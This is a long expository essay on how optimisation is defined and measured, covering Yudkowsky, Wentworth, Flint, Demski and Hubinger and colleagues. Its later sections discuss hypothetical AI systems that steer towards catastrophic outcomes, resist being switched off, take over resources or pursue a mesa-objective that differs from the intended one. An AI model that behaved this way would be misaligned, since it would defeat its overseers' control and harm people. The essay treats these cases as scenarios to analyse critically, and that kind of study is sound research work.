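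Altair's distinction explains why an ordering is enough to say that optimisation is happening, though not how much was gained or lost.

### Optimisation as compression

Expected utility can also be written in the language of information theory, as John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed. In base 2, his construction turns a utility function into a probability distribution:

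Q(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z = Σ 2^u(x).

Better outcomes get higher probabilities, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives u(x) = log₂ Z + log₂ Q(x). If P is the distribution of outcomes that a system brings about, its expected utility is therefore

E(u; P) = log₂ Z + Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = log₂ Z − H(P) − D(P‖Q).

The last step uses the definitions of entropy and KL divergence. For three outcomes with utilities 2, 0 and 0, Z is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so Q gives them probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If the system always reaches the best outcome, the entropy of P is zero and the divergence is log₂ 1.5, or 0.58. Since log₂ 6 is 2.58, the formula gives 2.58 − 0 − 0.58 = 2, which is the utility of the best outcome.

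Expected utility is linked to compression because an efficient code gives likelier outcomes shorter descriptions, as Morse code uses a single dot for the common letter E and longer sequences for rare letters. An efficient code for the distribution Q uses −log₂ Q(x) bits for outcome x, which here means 0.58 bits for the best outcome and 2.58 for each of the others. (Fractions of a bit make sense when many outcomes are encoded together.) The average length under P is H(P) + D(P‖Q), so raising expected utility by one unit shortens the average description by one bit. In Wentworth's example of building a house, the code is designed for a world that probably contains a house, so a pile of lumber takes more bits to describe than the finished building.

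Lowering entropy doesn't always raise expected utility. If the three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is 1.58 bits and the expected utility is 0.67. A system that always produces the second outcome has zero entropy, but its expected utility also falls to zero because the divergence from Q rises from 0.33 to 2.58. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* compares optimisation to work in physics, which is force times distance, and defines the distance as the difference in entropy between a starting and a final macrostate (a coarse description that many exact states fit). This difference doesn't by itself show whether the final state is better.

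Making P match Q is not enough either. It would bring the divergence to zero, but the system would reach the best outcome only two-thirds of the time, giving an expected utility of 1.33. Wentworth's description of optimisation as making the world look like a particular model is accurate only when the entropy is fixed. He fixes it by adding variables. For example, if a system can choose between using a coin flip and a die roll, we can suppose that both happen anyway and include both results in the description, so that the choice no longer affects the total entropy.

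Q describes where the world is heading, and the mathematics doesn't require it to be inside the system. When a reader took Q for the optimiser's own picture of the world, Wentworth replied that P belongs to an outside observer and that there need not be a separate optimiser. He also suspected, although the equivalence doesn't prove it, that a system can shorten the description only so far unless its actions depend on the state of its environment, and that it needs knowledge to go further.

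Compression can be a poor guide to how much a system achieves. One commenter imagined a world with 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, of which somebody dislikes a random quarter. Specifying one of the states she likes still takes 99.58 bits, so fully satisfying her saves only 0.42 bits. Wentworth thought this result was correct, because her target is large and easy to hit.

The commenter then described a wall with ten rows of ten cubby-holes, and ten heavy rocks. Filling the top row takes more work than filling the bottom row, but both narrow the possible arrangements equally. Wentworth answered that the energy spent on lifting rocks could have served other purposes, so the description should include the rest of the world. The commenter pointed out that spent energy usually becomes waste heat, which has many more possible states than a charged battery. Wentworth's answer accounts for the energy used only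 by enlarging the system, so the number of bits depends on how much of the world we include.

The equivalence doesn't fix the unit of utility either. Utilities of 4, 0 and 0 express the same preferences as 2, 0 and 0 but double the number of bits saved. Unlimited utilities cause a different problem. If each paperclip is worth one unit and there could be any number of them, Z is infinite and Q doesn't exist. Wentworth avoids this by leaving out Z and comparing only differences in code length, which remain finite.

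Readers also recognised the idea from the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory of active inference represents preferences as a probability distribution. MacDermott commented that one term in Friston's formula for choosing actions is the same average code length. Another term in the formula rewards gathering information.

### Bits lost over a distance

*Optimization at a Distance* (Wentworth, 2022) restricts optimisation to effects on things far away. If any change in a system's outcomes counted, a rock could be said to optimise its own behaviour, since it always does exactly what it does. The paper represents the world as a network of causes and effects, in which two parts are far apart if there are many layers between them. For example, somebody planning a party acts now to affect an event next week, and the layers in between could be the state of the world at each moment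 until then.

Most effects of an agent's body disappear with distance. Its effects on individual air molecules, for instance, remain only in a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth treats the effects that remain as the agent's real actions, so we don't have to decide exactly where the agent's body ends.

One reader gave bacteria as a counterexample, because they follow chemicals right next to them. Wentworth answered that the bacteria are steering their own future state, which is far away in time. He acknowledged that the post left out robustness to changes in the environment, which he regards as another necessary condition.

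The bits of optimisation at each layer are the KL divergence D(with‖without) between the layer's distributions with and without the optimiser. Wentworth's next post in the series proves that this number cannot increase with distance from the optimiser. The proof assumes that the transition probabilities from each layer to the next are the same in both cases, so the optimiser has an effect only through its direct outputs.

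Take two neighbouring layers, M₁ and M₂, and write D(M₁, M₂) for the divergence over both together. We can split it in two ways:

D(M₁, M₂) = D(M₁) + D(M₂ | M₁) = D(M₂) + D(M₁ | M₂).

D(M₂ | M₁) is zero because M₁ leads to M₂ in the same way with or without the optimiser, and D(M₁ | M₂) can't be negative. So D(M₂) is at most D(M₁), and the same argument applies to every later layer.

Suppose a lamp's switch would be on or off with equal probability, but somebody always turns it on. This is 1 bit of optimisation. If a faulty wire reverses the signal 10% of the time, the lamp is on 90% of the time and 0.53 bits remain. After a second such wire, 0.32 bits remain.

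As one reader noted, this is a textbook result closely related to the second law of thermodynamics, and it requires the layers to be in a proper causal order. It doesn't apply directly to a driver who keeps watching the road and correcting his course, because his later actions change how one moment leads to the next. A commenter on *Optimization at a Distance* likewise complained that the picture had no long chains running from agent to environment and back, and Wentworth agreed that a model of agency needs them.

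The dispute over the reference distribution, which describes what would happen without the optimiser, is more serious. One reader applied the theorem to an online game that accepts 10,000 yes-or-no inputs a second. In an hour the player supplies at most 36 million bits, so anything she can reliably make happen must have had a chance of at least 1 in 2^36,000,000 without her. Another reader replied that this assumes the keys would otherwise be pressed at random. If there would otherwise be no input, any key press is infinitely surprising and the theorem sets no limit. If the key presses would be random, the limit is finite but nearly obvious, because any sequence she types already had that chance of occurring.

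*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* proposes choosing a reference agent, which may be one that does nothing, and measuring how much better or worse other agents do. This makes the comparison definite, but someone still has to choose the reference agent. In a comment on *Optimisation Measures*, Altair quoted the essay *Meaning and Agency* to raise a deeper difficulty. To construct the baseline, we have to forget the agent while keeping everything else we know. That requires already knowing which part of the world is the agent, so we can use the measurement only to confirm agents we already suspect.

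Small inputs can still have enormous effects. A reader imagined sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligent AI, which then remakes the world. This is consistent with the theorem, because someone typing at random would have a small but not negligible chance of producing the same lines. The reply was that the sender can't choose the AI's target freely, since specifying a particular target takes more bits.

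### The measures on one example

The table uses the same three equally likely outcomes. The worst has utility 0, the middle one has utility 1, and the best has utility 100 in the first case and 1.01 in the second. For each case, the table shows the scores of a system that always reaches the middle outcome and one that always reaches the best. Gain in expected utility is divided by the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes, and code length saved counts one unit of utility as one bit.

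| Measure | Middle (best = 100) | Middle (best = 1.01) | Best (= 100) | Best (= 1.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's optimisation power | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Utility-weighted version | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Altair's ratio (2012) | −0.97 | 0.49 | 1.97 | 0.51 |
| Gain in expected utility | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | −0.58 | 1.56 | infinite | infinite |
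| Fall in entropy | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| KL divergence from the baseline | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Code length saved | −32.67 | 0.33 | 66.33 | 0.34 |

When the best outcome is worth 100, a random draw is worth 33.67 on average, so a system that always reaches the middle outcome does much worse than chance. Four of the measures are negative for this system, while Yudkowsky's is positive because the system avoids the worst outcome. The entropy reduction and the KL divergence would both be 1.58 bits even for a system that always reached the worst outcome.

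When the best outcome has a utility of 1.01, Garrabrant's measure gives 1.56 bits for the middle outcome, although the gain in utility is only 0.33. A system can then match an expected utility of 1 only by bringing the chance of the worst outcome below 1%, which requires a large change from the baseline.

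## Optimisation as movement from a wide basin to a small target

Most measures of optimisation need a baseline for what the world would be like without the optimiser, and nobody has a reliable way to work that out. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint avoids the problem by treating the optimiser and the thing it works on as a single physical system and asking where that system tends to go.

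### Flint's definition

Flint calls a system optimising if it tends to move into a small target set from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way.

One of Flint's examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. The system is everything in the chamber, including the people. The basin is the set of arrangements with able builders and usable materials, and the target is the much smaller set in which a house matches the blueprint. If somebody takes down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day. But if somebody scrambles the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, no builders are left and no house will appear. The scrambling has pushed the system out of its basin, and Flint says that a system "dies" when this happens.

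Another example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts it to lower (x² − 2)². We can overwrite x in the middle of a run and the program will still arrive at 1.41421, whereas overwriting a variable in most programs causes a crash or a wrong answer. The basin is smaller than Flint's description of it as every number the computer can store. With the step size in his code, any guess between 0 and 15 works, but a guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, a guess of exactly 0 never moves, and a guess above about 22.4 produces ever larger numbers.

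Many physical systems don't recover like this. If we move one of several billiard balls while they bounce around a table, they come to rest in a different arrangement. If we nudge a satellite, it enters a new orbit and doesn't return to the old one.

A minimal optimising system is a single number that starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and is repeatedly halved. After seven steps the number is within 1/128, or about 0.008, of zero. If the target is everything within 0.01 of zero, every starting point in the basin has led to it. The target is one-hundredth as wide as the basin, which is 6.6 bits by Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power if all starting points are equally likely. If somebody resets the number to 0.8, seven more halvings bring it back to the target. The system does this without planning, and its rule, "divide by two", contains no reference to the target.

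A review of *The ground of optimization* argued that the part of the definition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbed system that is still in the basin will by definition reach the target. The reviewer said the rest of the definition is the standard concept of an attractor from dynamical systems theory, which studies how states change over time. The redundancy argument holds for a single disturbance but not for a continual one. If 0.1 is added to the repeatedly halved number after every step, the number ends up close to 0.2 and never settles in the target, although no addition takes it out of the basin.

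Philosophers and biologists had long described goal-directed behaviour in similar terms. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) follows the philosopher Ernest Nagel in giving it two features, neither of which requires an intention. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after being knocked off it, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from different starting points. *Mind Everywhere*, a paper on goal-directedness in biology, counts the possibility of giving the system a new goal as part of plasticity, while Flint treats it as a separate property.

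### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is one of three dimensions along which Flint describes optimising systems. It is how many aspects of a system we can disturb, and how much, before the system stops reaching its target. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom even if we move it or change its speed, but not if we put a barrier in its way or reshape it into a cube. If we add a capable robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift it over the barrier. Flint therefore considers optimisation a matter of degree, with the ball near one end and the robot further along.

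The robot also makes the system more fragile in some respects. A single wrong bit in its memory might disable it, while hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling. A single score may therefore not capture robustness. Alex Altair doubts that there is one intuitive measure, and his *Draft* on an "optimization toolbox" suggests looking at how well the system does across the starting states we think likely.

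Duality is how clearly we can divide a system into a part that does the optimising and a part being optimised. When a robot moves a vase, the division is obvious. A tree growing in a sealed plot of soil and air has no such division. We can move the soil, cut off branches or cut through the trunk at the base, and the tree grows again towards its full size. Flint considers whether the DNA could be the optimising part, but every cell has its own copy, and the copies do nothing without the rest of the cell. A reader noted that a well-built AI should also survive the loss of a server or a corrupted disk. Flint agreed that duality is therefore a poor test for whether a system contains an AI.

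A system is retargetable if a tiny change gives it a different target but leaves it just as good at reaching it. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else. No tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place, and we would have to alter the genes in all of a tree's cells at once to change the shape of its leaves. Another reader observed that it is easier to retarget a system through its sensors than through the parts that act. We can make a house warmer by turning up the thermostat or by making its thermometer read too low.

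A planner with an explicit goal should be easy to retarget, but being easy to retarget is not evidence of planning. The halving rule involves no planning, yet changing it to "divide by two and add 0.25" makes the number settle at 0.5 instead of zero.

### Hard cases

Some definitions count a thing as an optimiser if it makes some quantity much higher than it would otherwise be. Daniel Filan pointed out that a bottle cap would then be optimising for water in the bottle, since without the cap the water might spill or evaporate. Flint replies that the water only stays where it is. The basin and the target are both the set of arrangements with all the water inside, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

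Someone at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory thought this answer depended on how Flint had drawn the basin. She imagined a sealed room and a special cap that lets water molecules into the bottle but not out, so that every water molecule in the room eventually ends up inside. This is an optimising system if the basin includes arrangements with water elsewhere in the room, but not if it includes only those with the water already in the bottle, even though the cap behaves the same way in both cases. She suggested requiring that the basin be larger than the target and then judging the system by its behaviour, a test that an ordinary cap still fails.

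The definition that excludes the bottle cap can also exclude a highly capable AI. One commenter imagined an AI that wants only to keep a chess set in a certain position, and doesn't care what happens once something has disturbed it. Its target is the same as its basin, so like the cap it doesn't count as an optimising system, even if it would go to great lengths to keep people away from the board.

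Simple attractors such as the ball and the halving rule qualify as optimising systems, even though they are unimpressive. *Defining optimization* accepts this result and treats agents as a more interesting class of optimiser. Altair gave a similar answer when a reader of his introductory *Draft* said that a solar flare would probably count. Using the word this broadly is reasonable, but it means that being an optimising system doesn't by itself imply planning.

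This definition makes it harder to cheat by choosing the target afterwards than Yudkowsky's measure did. If we call the billiard balls' final arrangement their target, a nudge will send them to a different one. If we widen the target to every arrangement in which they might stop, it is no longer small. But we still have some freedom to choose. The Johns Hopkins reader observed that drag from the thin upper atmosphere eventually brings a satellite down, so it does have a target, which is scorched debris on the ground. If the satellite has thrusters that correct its orbit, and we count them as part of the system, the orbit becomes the target instead.

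Like Yudkowsky, Altair uses short descriptions to rule out arbitrary targets. In his *Draft* on detecting optimisation, he looks for end states with low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short computer program can produce them. This test can find patterns that people would miss, such as coin flips that spell out pi in binary. He adds that a target stored inside a system must have a short description, because it has to fit into a small part of that system. The test doesn't resolve the satellite example, though, because "junk on the ground" is also a short description.

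Decay is another awkward case because it leads to much the same result from nearly any starting point. Leaves rot, metal bars reach an even temperature, and the universe as a whole drifts towards a thin, uniform gas. Flint answers that these end states are large targets. Almost every possible arrangement of the universe's particles, for example, is already close to a uniform gas, so that target fills nearly the whole basin. He excludes bombs for the same reason, since things can be in pieces in so many ways. An AI that systematically took things apart would count as an optimiser, if only because it would keep itself intact.

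Whether a metal bar that settles to an even temperature counts as an optimiser depends on how we count its possible states. Most arrangements of the bar's atoms give it a nearly even temperature, so by that count the target is not small. But if we count the possible patterns of temperature along the bar, weighting each equally, an even temperature is one pattern among a great many, and the bar looks like a strong optimiser.

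Flint sets no threshold for how small the target must be. In the comments he suggested measuring the degree of optimisation by comparing the target's size with the basin's, but this ratio is easy to inflate because we can add any number of irrelevant variables that the system resets to zero at each step. If we add ten to the halving system, each with the same basin and target as the original number, the score rises from 6.6 bits to 73, although the system does nothing more of interest. The reader who raised this problem suggested that we might require the simplest description of the state space, but expected people to still disagree about which description was simplest.

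John Wentworth objected that some optimisers don't move gradually towards anything. For example, a program might find the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation in one go. Another reader replied that the memory reserved for the answer can hold anything at the start and holds the right answer at the end, so the program does go from a large set of states to a small one. Wentworth pointed out that the same is true of any deterministic program that produces an output. The other reader accepted this and counted all such programs as optimisers, though not interesting ones.

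### The Game of Life

In 2021, Ramana Kumar and a co-author made some of these concepts precise for John Conway's Game of Life, in a study listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Dynamical systems* page. The game is played on an infinite grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The rules do not distinguish between an agent and its surroundings.

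The study represents the agent as a pattern of live cells and its surroundings as another pattern, called a context. We insert the agent into the context and run the game. The agent is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the board eventually has that property in every context. Its basin of attraction is the largest set of contexts for which this is true. A context can also include a disturbance that arrives later, such as a glider (a small shape that travels diagonally) that will hit the agent after a hundred steps.

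A block of four live cells stays where it is, like the bottle cap. A glider is like the satellite, because it doesn't return to its course after something deflects it. An "eater" is like the ball in the valley. It absorbs gliders that reach it from the right direction and then recovers its shape, leaving the rest of the board empty. A hypothetical eater that moved around in search of other patterns would be like the valley with the robot.

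A pattern is retargetable if small changes can make it robust for different properties within the same contexts. A glider gun is retargetable because rotating it sends its stream of gliders into a different quarter of the board. A pattern that works as a computer is also retargetable, because changing its input changes its output. But that computer can't be robust in contexts that alter its input, so the study suggests that robustness and retargetability may conflict.

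The definitions admit some trivial cases, such as a block on an empty board, which is robust for remaining a block. The two researchers at first counted the empty board as an optimising system because a few stray cells usually die and leave it empty again. They changed their minds when they realised that any finite pattern recovers in the same way from stray cells far away. They also found no clearly correct way to measure the size of a property or a set of contexts. They left open whether a pattern that is robust in some class of contexts must do something like perception, which is a small-scale version of the question of whether optimisation implies internal planning.

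Altair proposed testing a glider gun by flipping one cell on the board, running the game for 1,000 steps and counting the gliders, then repeating this for every other cell. He expected that most flips would either make no difference or ruin the gun, and that the cells that ruined it would show where the optimiser was. He had not run the experiment when he described it.

### How a part can converge when the whole cannot

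A whole board can converge in the Game of Life because many different boards turn into the same one. Daniel C explains in a 2025 post on thermodynamics and optimisation that the laws of physics are reversible, so two different exact states never become the same state. In classical mechanics, a region of state space also keeps its volume as the system evolves, however much its shape changes. This is Liouville's theorem. If every state in the basin ends up in the target set, the target set must have at least as much volume as the basin, so a closed system can't converge as a whole. Measured by volume, even the target of the sealed chamber with the builders is no smaller than its basin.

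Part of a system can still converge if another part spreads out. Suppose the halving system has a second number, y, that doubles whenever x halves:

(x, y) → (x/2, 2y).

If x and y both start between −1 and 1, the possible states form a square with an area of 4. After seven steps, x is within 1/128 of zero and y can be anywhere between −128 and 128. The square has become a strip 1/64 wide and 256 long, so its area is still 4. Someone who looks only at x sees it converge, but y has gained the 7 bits of uncertainty that x lost.

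In the valley example, heat corresponds to y. Paul Christiano noted in the comments on Flint's essay that a fixed amount of energy can move a ball in only a few ways but can warm the ball and its surroundings in a vast number of ways. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, proposed that a system whose target is X bits smaller than its basin must get rid of at least X bits of entropy.

Daniel C distinguishes three ways an agent can reduce the entropy of one thing without reducing the total. The first is to release heat into the surroundings. The second is to move the uncertainty into its own memory. For example, if a switch is equally likely to be on or off, an agent with a blank memory can record its position and then turn it off if it is on. The switch is now certainly off, but the record is equally likely to read "on" or "off", so 1 bit of entropy has moved from the switch to the memory. The third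 is to use information the agent already has. If it recorded the position earlier, the switch and the memory share 1 bit of mutual information, and their joint entropy is 1 bit both before and after the agent turns the switch off.

Maxwell's demon is an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules by opening and closing a tiny door. It uses the second way, and can keep sorting only while it has free memory. Similarly, the one-way bottle cap, which lets molecules in but never out, would violate the second law of thermodynamics unless it used energy or stored information.

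Optimisation in a closed system is therefore temporary. The builders' chamber eventually runs out of power, and everything in it decays. Flint suggests that we could assume an outside source of power, or ask only where the system goes before some time limit. Either would work. Flint's definition doesn't need a baseline without the optimiser, but someone does have to choose which variables matter. In the example with two numbers, an observer who cared about y would see it scatter.

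### Dropping the split between agent and environment

Treating the system as a whole lets Flint describe a tree as optimising without finding an optimiser in it. He takes the same approach to another of Filan's puzzles, which is whether a man's liver optimises his bank balance, since he would earn nothing without a liver. Flint says the man and the economy together form an optimising system. He thinks asking which part does the optimising makes no more sense than asking whether a star or its planet does the orbiting.

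Filan replied that the liver is clearly an optimiser, because it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep the body stable. He was asking whether it optimises income, and he thought it did not. Flint could treat the liver and the blood it cleans as a smaller optimising system, but he would still need a reason to assign the liver that system's target rather than the bank balance.

To reintroduce agents, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that an object solves a task if adding it to an environment turns that environment into an optimising system for the task's target. Its intelligence is more general if it can solve many different tasks. This works well for a robot, but it again requires comparing the world with and without the object. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* uses "optimizing system" for the whole and "optimizer" for the particular region, if there is one, to which we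 can attribute the optimisation.

The reviewer who called the disturbance clause redundant thought Flint's definition also left out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in, so it has to find that out, unlike a ball in a valley. The reviewer warned that ignoring learning would put AI risks in the same category as pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

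A target set also doesn't allow for degrees of success. Someone trying to travel as fast as possible never reaches a target, because she could always go faster. Flint noticed the same problem with the bank balance, which has no upper limit. He was reluctant to replace the target set with a ranking of states, because we can always find some ranking that a system moves up.

Filan had wanted a definition that people could check by reading a program, without running it. He worried that someone might train a neural network to control a machine without realising that the network had become an optimiser. Flint's definition doesn't meet this need, because it depends on where a system goes and how it responds to disturbances. To apply it to an unfamiliar program, we would usually have to run the program.

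## How arguments about advanced AI use the concept

The best-known argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic defines optimisation by its results, so it doesn't depend on what is inside the machine. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that people dismiss as mechanical and "not really intelligent", yet it finds a sequence of actions by which it breaks into the internet, builds molecular machines and kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether or not the AI is capable of real thought. By the same reasoning, an AI that can barely steer the future can do little harm or good, whatever it is like inside.

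We can set the argument out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system could become able to steer the world into states that rank high in its own preference ordering, even when people try to stop it.
2. Skill at steering doesn't determine what the ordering is.
3. Orderings that differ from ours in important ways tend to give high ranks to states that we would find terrible.
4. A powerful enough system with such an ordering would therefore bring about a terrible state, whether or not it is "really" intelligent.

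In 2008 Yudkowsky claimed only that some possible minds would steer towards futures that are not good. That makes a catastrophe possible, but anyone arguing that one is likely must also show that training will probably produce a harmful preference ordering. An AI's preferences could differ from ours without posing a great threat, for example if the only difference were that it preferred slightly bluer houses.

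The critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that AI safety researchers have no standard argument to respond to, but they think *If Anyone Builds It*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, comes closest. The book's online supplement defends the premise that greater skill doesn't make aims converge by comparing steering towards an outcome with prediction. Suppose several AIs forecast the next image from a webcam pointed at the sky, and we score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the image that appeared. As the AIs improve, they will all expect blue, grey or black. More data and computing power may correct a wrong forecast without further help. But two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilled, and making them both more skilled won't bring their aims together.

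Yudkowsky and Soares don't think building a machine that only predicts would avoid the problem. Good predictions sometimes require experiments, and running an experiment can involve steering. For example, a physicist who finds halfway through that her magnets are too weak has to change her plan.

The comparison shows that an AI can be skilled without having the right aims, but it doesn't show how often this will happen, because developers try to train both. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it should be possible in principle to give an AI the right aims. They think it will be hard in practice because no simple score measures how good an AI's aims are.

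### What it means for a machine to want something

*Resources for Chapter 3* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that an AI "wants" something, in the book's sense, if it behaves as though it does, reliably steering towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. The AI does not need to have human-style feelings.

Hanson's objection that we could explain any behaviour as pursuing some preference applies here too. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) shows how to construct, for any system, a utility function that the system maximises. The function equals 1 if the system does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, so even a brick maximises such a function.

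Yudkowsky and Soares take von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to imply, roughly, that anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of beliefs and a utility function. Their example of inefficiency is Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, can't reach them and decides that they are sour. He later refuses to buy them cheaply from a rabbit who can jump higher. He should have paid if he wanted the grapes, and otherwise he wasted energy on the jump. But a utility function over whole sequences of events could rank "jump, fail, then refuse" above everything else, in which case the fox wasted nothing. The supplement allows for this by saying only that no simple utility function that stays the same over time fits him.

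The theorem therefore can't show that a capable AI will have a simple, lasting goal. The argument has to rest on what the AI does, such as reaching the same outcome despite many different obstacles.

Chess programs show why the range of obstacles matters. In an online discussion of this behavioural sense of "want", one reader pointed out that a chess program does nothing if somebody flips the board or refuses to move its pieces. The reader argued that either the program wants to win, in which case we can't infer anything about real-world behaviour from wanting, or it doesn't, in which case a machine can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything. This is a good objection to arguing from skill alone, because a chess program steers positions on a board, while a catastrophe requires a system that can steer a world containing people who might switch it off.

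### From useful tasks to unwanted ones

In the comments on Flint's essay, Rohin Shah tried to rebuild the argument from his idea that an AI is more general if it can solve more kinds of task. He judged performance on each task by how quickly the AI reaches the target and how many disturbances it withstands.

Shah argued that as AIs become more general, people will apply them to more economically useful tasks. The AIs will also become robust to more disturbances, possibly including attempts to turn them off. We might eventually have an AI that robustly brings about something nobody intended.

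Flint pointed out a complication in defining generality. A robot that can put a vase anywhere must be told where to put it, but changing the coordinates in its memory makes it, strictly speaking, a different object for each task. Shah was happy for each task to come with a specification. This would also separate ability from willingness. Shah might be able to lock puppies in cages, for example, but he wouldn't do it, so his ordinary behaviour would never reveal the ability.

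The argument's weakest step is from robustness in general to robustness against being turned off. A delivery robot may cope with rain, stairs and roadworks and still stop whenever someone presses its off switch. It would resist if training had rewarded it for resisting, or if it could work out that it can't deliver parcels while switched off. Working that out takes some ability to predict and plan, so our estimate of the danger may depend on what happens inside the machine, which the argument is meant to ignore.

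### Optimisers defined by internal search

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for options that score well on an explicit objective. Training is a search of this kind, because it adjusts a network's parameters to score well on a base objective, which the programmers specify. If the trained network also searches for options that score well on an objective of its own, it is a mesa-optimiser and that objective is its mesa-objective. Nobody specifies the mesa-objective directly, so it may only resemble the base objective. For instance, suppose we reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to look for doors or for red things. If it learned to look for red things, then in a new maze with blue doors and red furniture it would navigate skilfully to the furniture. The problem of making the mesa-objective match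 the base objective is called inner alignment.

The paper assumes that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though it acknowledges in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimiser" for two different kinds of process. A selection process can try out any of the options and get feedback on each one, and only its final choice counts. Simulated annealing, which repeatedly changes a candidate solution and tests the result, is an example. A control process, such as a missile's guidance system, acts in the world and can follow only one path, and each action affects what it can do next.

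A phone that plans the drive on the small map is a selection process, because it can score all eight routes and choose the one that leads to the airport, which is 3 bits of optimisation. The driver is a control process, because he makes the journey only once. If a bridge on the chosen route has closed since the map was made, the phone still finds the best of its eight options, but the car doesn't reach the airport. Demski argues that we judge a search within a model by how well it does in that model, and a controller by what happens in the world. Selection is also easier to measure, because we can compare the chosen option with a random one, while for control we have to imagine what would have happened otherwise.

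Powerful controllers often contain a selection process, as chess programs do, but Demski thinks a system can become agent-like before it contains one. He worries that a plant-like system, which steers through complicated feedback without searching, could also be badly misaligned, though it wouldn't plan a betrayal. He admits that the boundary between selection and control is unclear. In the multi-armed bandit problem, for example, a gambler chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown odds. The problem resembles selection because earlier choices don't change the machines, but it also resembles control because every pull costs or wins money.

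### How an argument can switch definitions

An argument about advanced AI can fail by changing the meaning of "optimiser" partway through. Suppose we train an agent on ten mazes until it always reaches the red door. It is an optimiser in the behavioural sense because it brings every maze to the same result. It doesn't follow that the agent has an objective and will skilfully look for a door, or for something red, in an eleventh maze. Only an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense must have an objective stored inside it. If the agent is a table listing the right turn at each junction of the ten mazes, it has no entries for an eleventh and will probably get lost.

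In *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Skalse criticises an argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines software that plans its own search for a solution so cleverly that it decides to begin by acquiring more computing power and eliminating people who might interrupt it. Skalse objects that software can run a very powerful search without choosing its outputs for their effects on the world. For example, a computer that solves large linear programs might even solve them better than one that also tries to stop people from turning it off.

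One reader suggested a possible missing step. If the software chose its next program by predicting which would deliver an answer soonest, it might pick one that gets onto the internet through a nearby router and buys faster hardware. The reader added that a fixed formula for estimating speed would not favour such a program. With this step, the argument is plausible, but it requires a search that takes the outside world into account, and a powerful search doesn't necessarily do that.

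### Why training might produce search

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when search is worthwhile. Suppose an environment has N versions, each needing a completely different policy. Training can apply P bits of optimisation in total. It can spend them on tuning the policy for each version, or on building a model that does x bits of optimisation for itself in whichever version it meets. If building that ability costs f(x) bits, each version gets

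(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and training should choose the x that makes this largest. For illustration, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With ten versions the best x is 5, so search supplies only 5 of about 1,000 bits. With a thousand versions it is best to spend everything on search, which gives each version 100 bits instead of 10.

The model may overstate the value of search because it assumes that nothing learned in one version helps in another. For example, a driver who learns to slow down before bends doesn't have to relearn this in each city.

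The other main argument, based on compression, is that training on just one maze might produce a general searcher. Training tends to favour simple policies, and a short path-finding program is simpler than a list of every turn in a long maze. The same program would also solve all the other mazes.

John Wentworth extended this argument in 2022. He uses "general-purpose search" to mean a process that takes in any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan. The process can ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use that solution to narrow down the full problem, so it doesn't have to invent complete plans and discard the bad ones. For example, somebody planning a trip to the shops finds a free hour in her calendar, picks a shop near where she will be, and leaves the exact route for later. Similarly, ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance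 to the exit, which is a useful guide to where to look first.

Wentworth observed that these shortcuts depend more on the environment than on the goal. A busy person starts with her calendar whether she is planning a holiday or a meeting, so the same shortcuts work for many goals. A search can also include smaller searches. For example, a planner can look for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle by first finding one from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a planner that accepts any two places can do both. He concluded that training in varied environments should favour a planner that accepts many goals over one with a single fixed goal.

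A critic of the compression argument answered that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't select for short programs. Short programs can be very slow. One of the shortest sorting programs, for example, shuffles the list at random until it is in order. A network has a limited number of steps to produce each output, and steps used to compare options can't be used to run well-tuned heuristics. The result might be a loose collection of heuristics with no search. The critic made an exception for environments with few regularities to exploit, such as randomised mazes.

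Hubinger and colleagues had also expected limits on running time to discourage search, and memory to encourage it, because a model that can store intermediate results has longer to finish a calculation. Models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering have something like this memory, so the critic's objection is weaker for them than for a network that has to answer at once. These models may still not search, even if they have enough time to.

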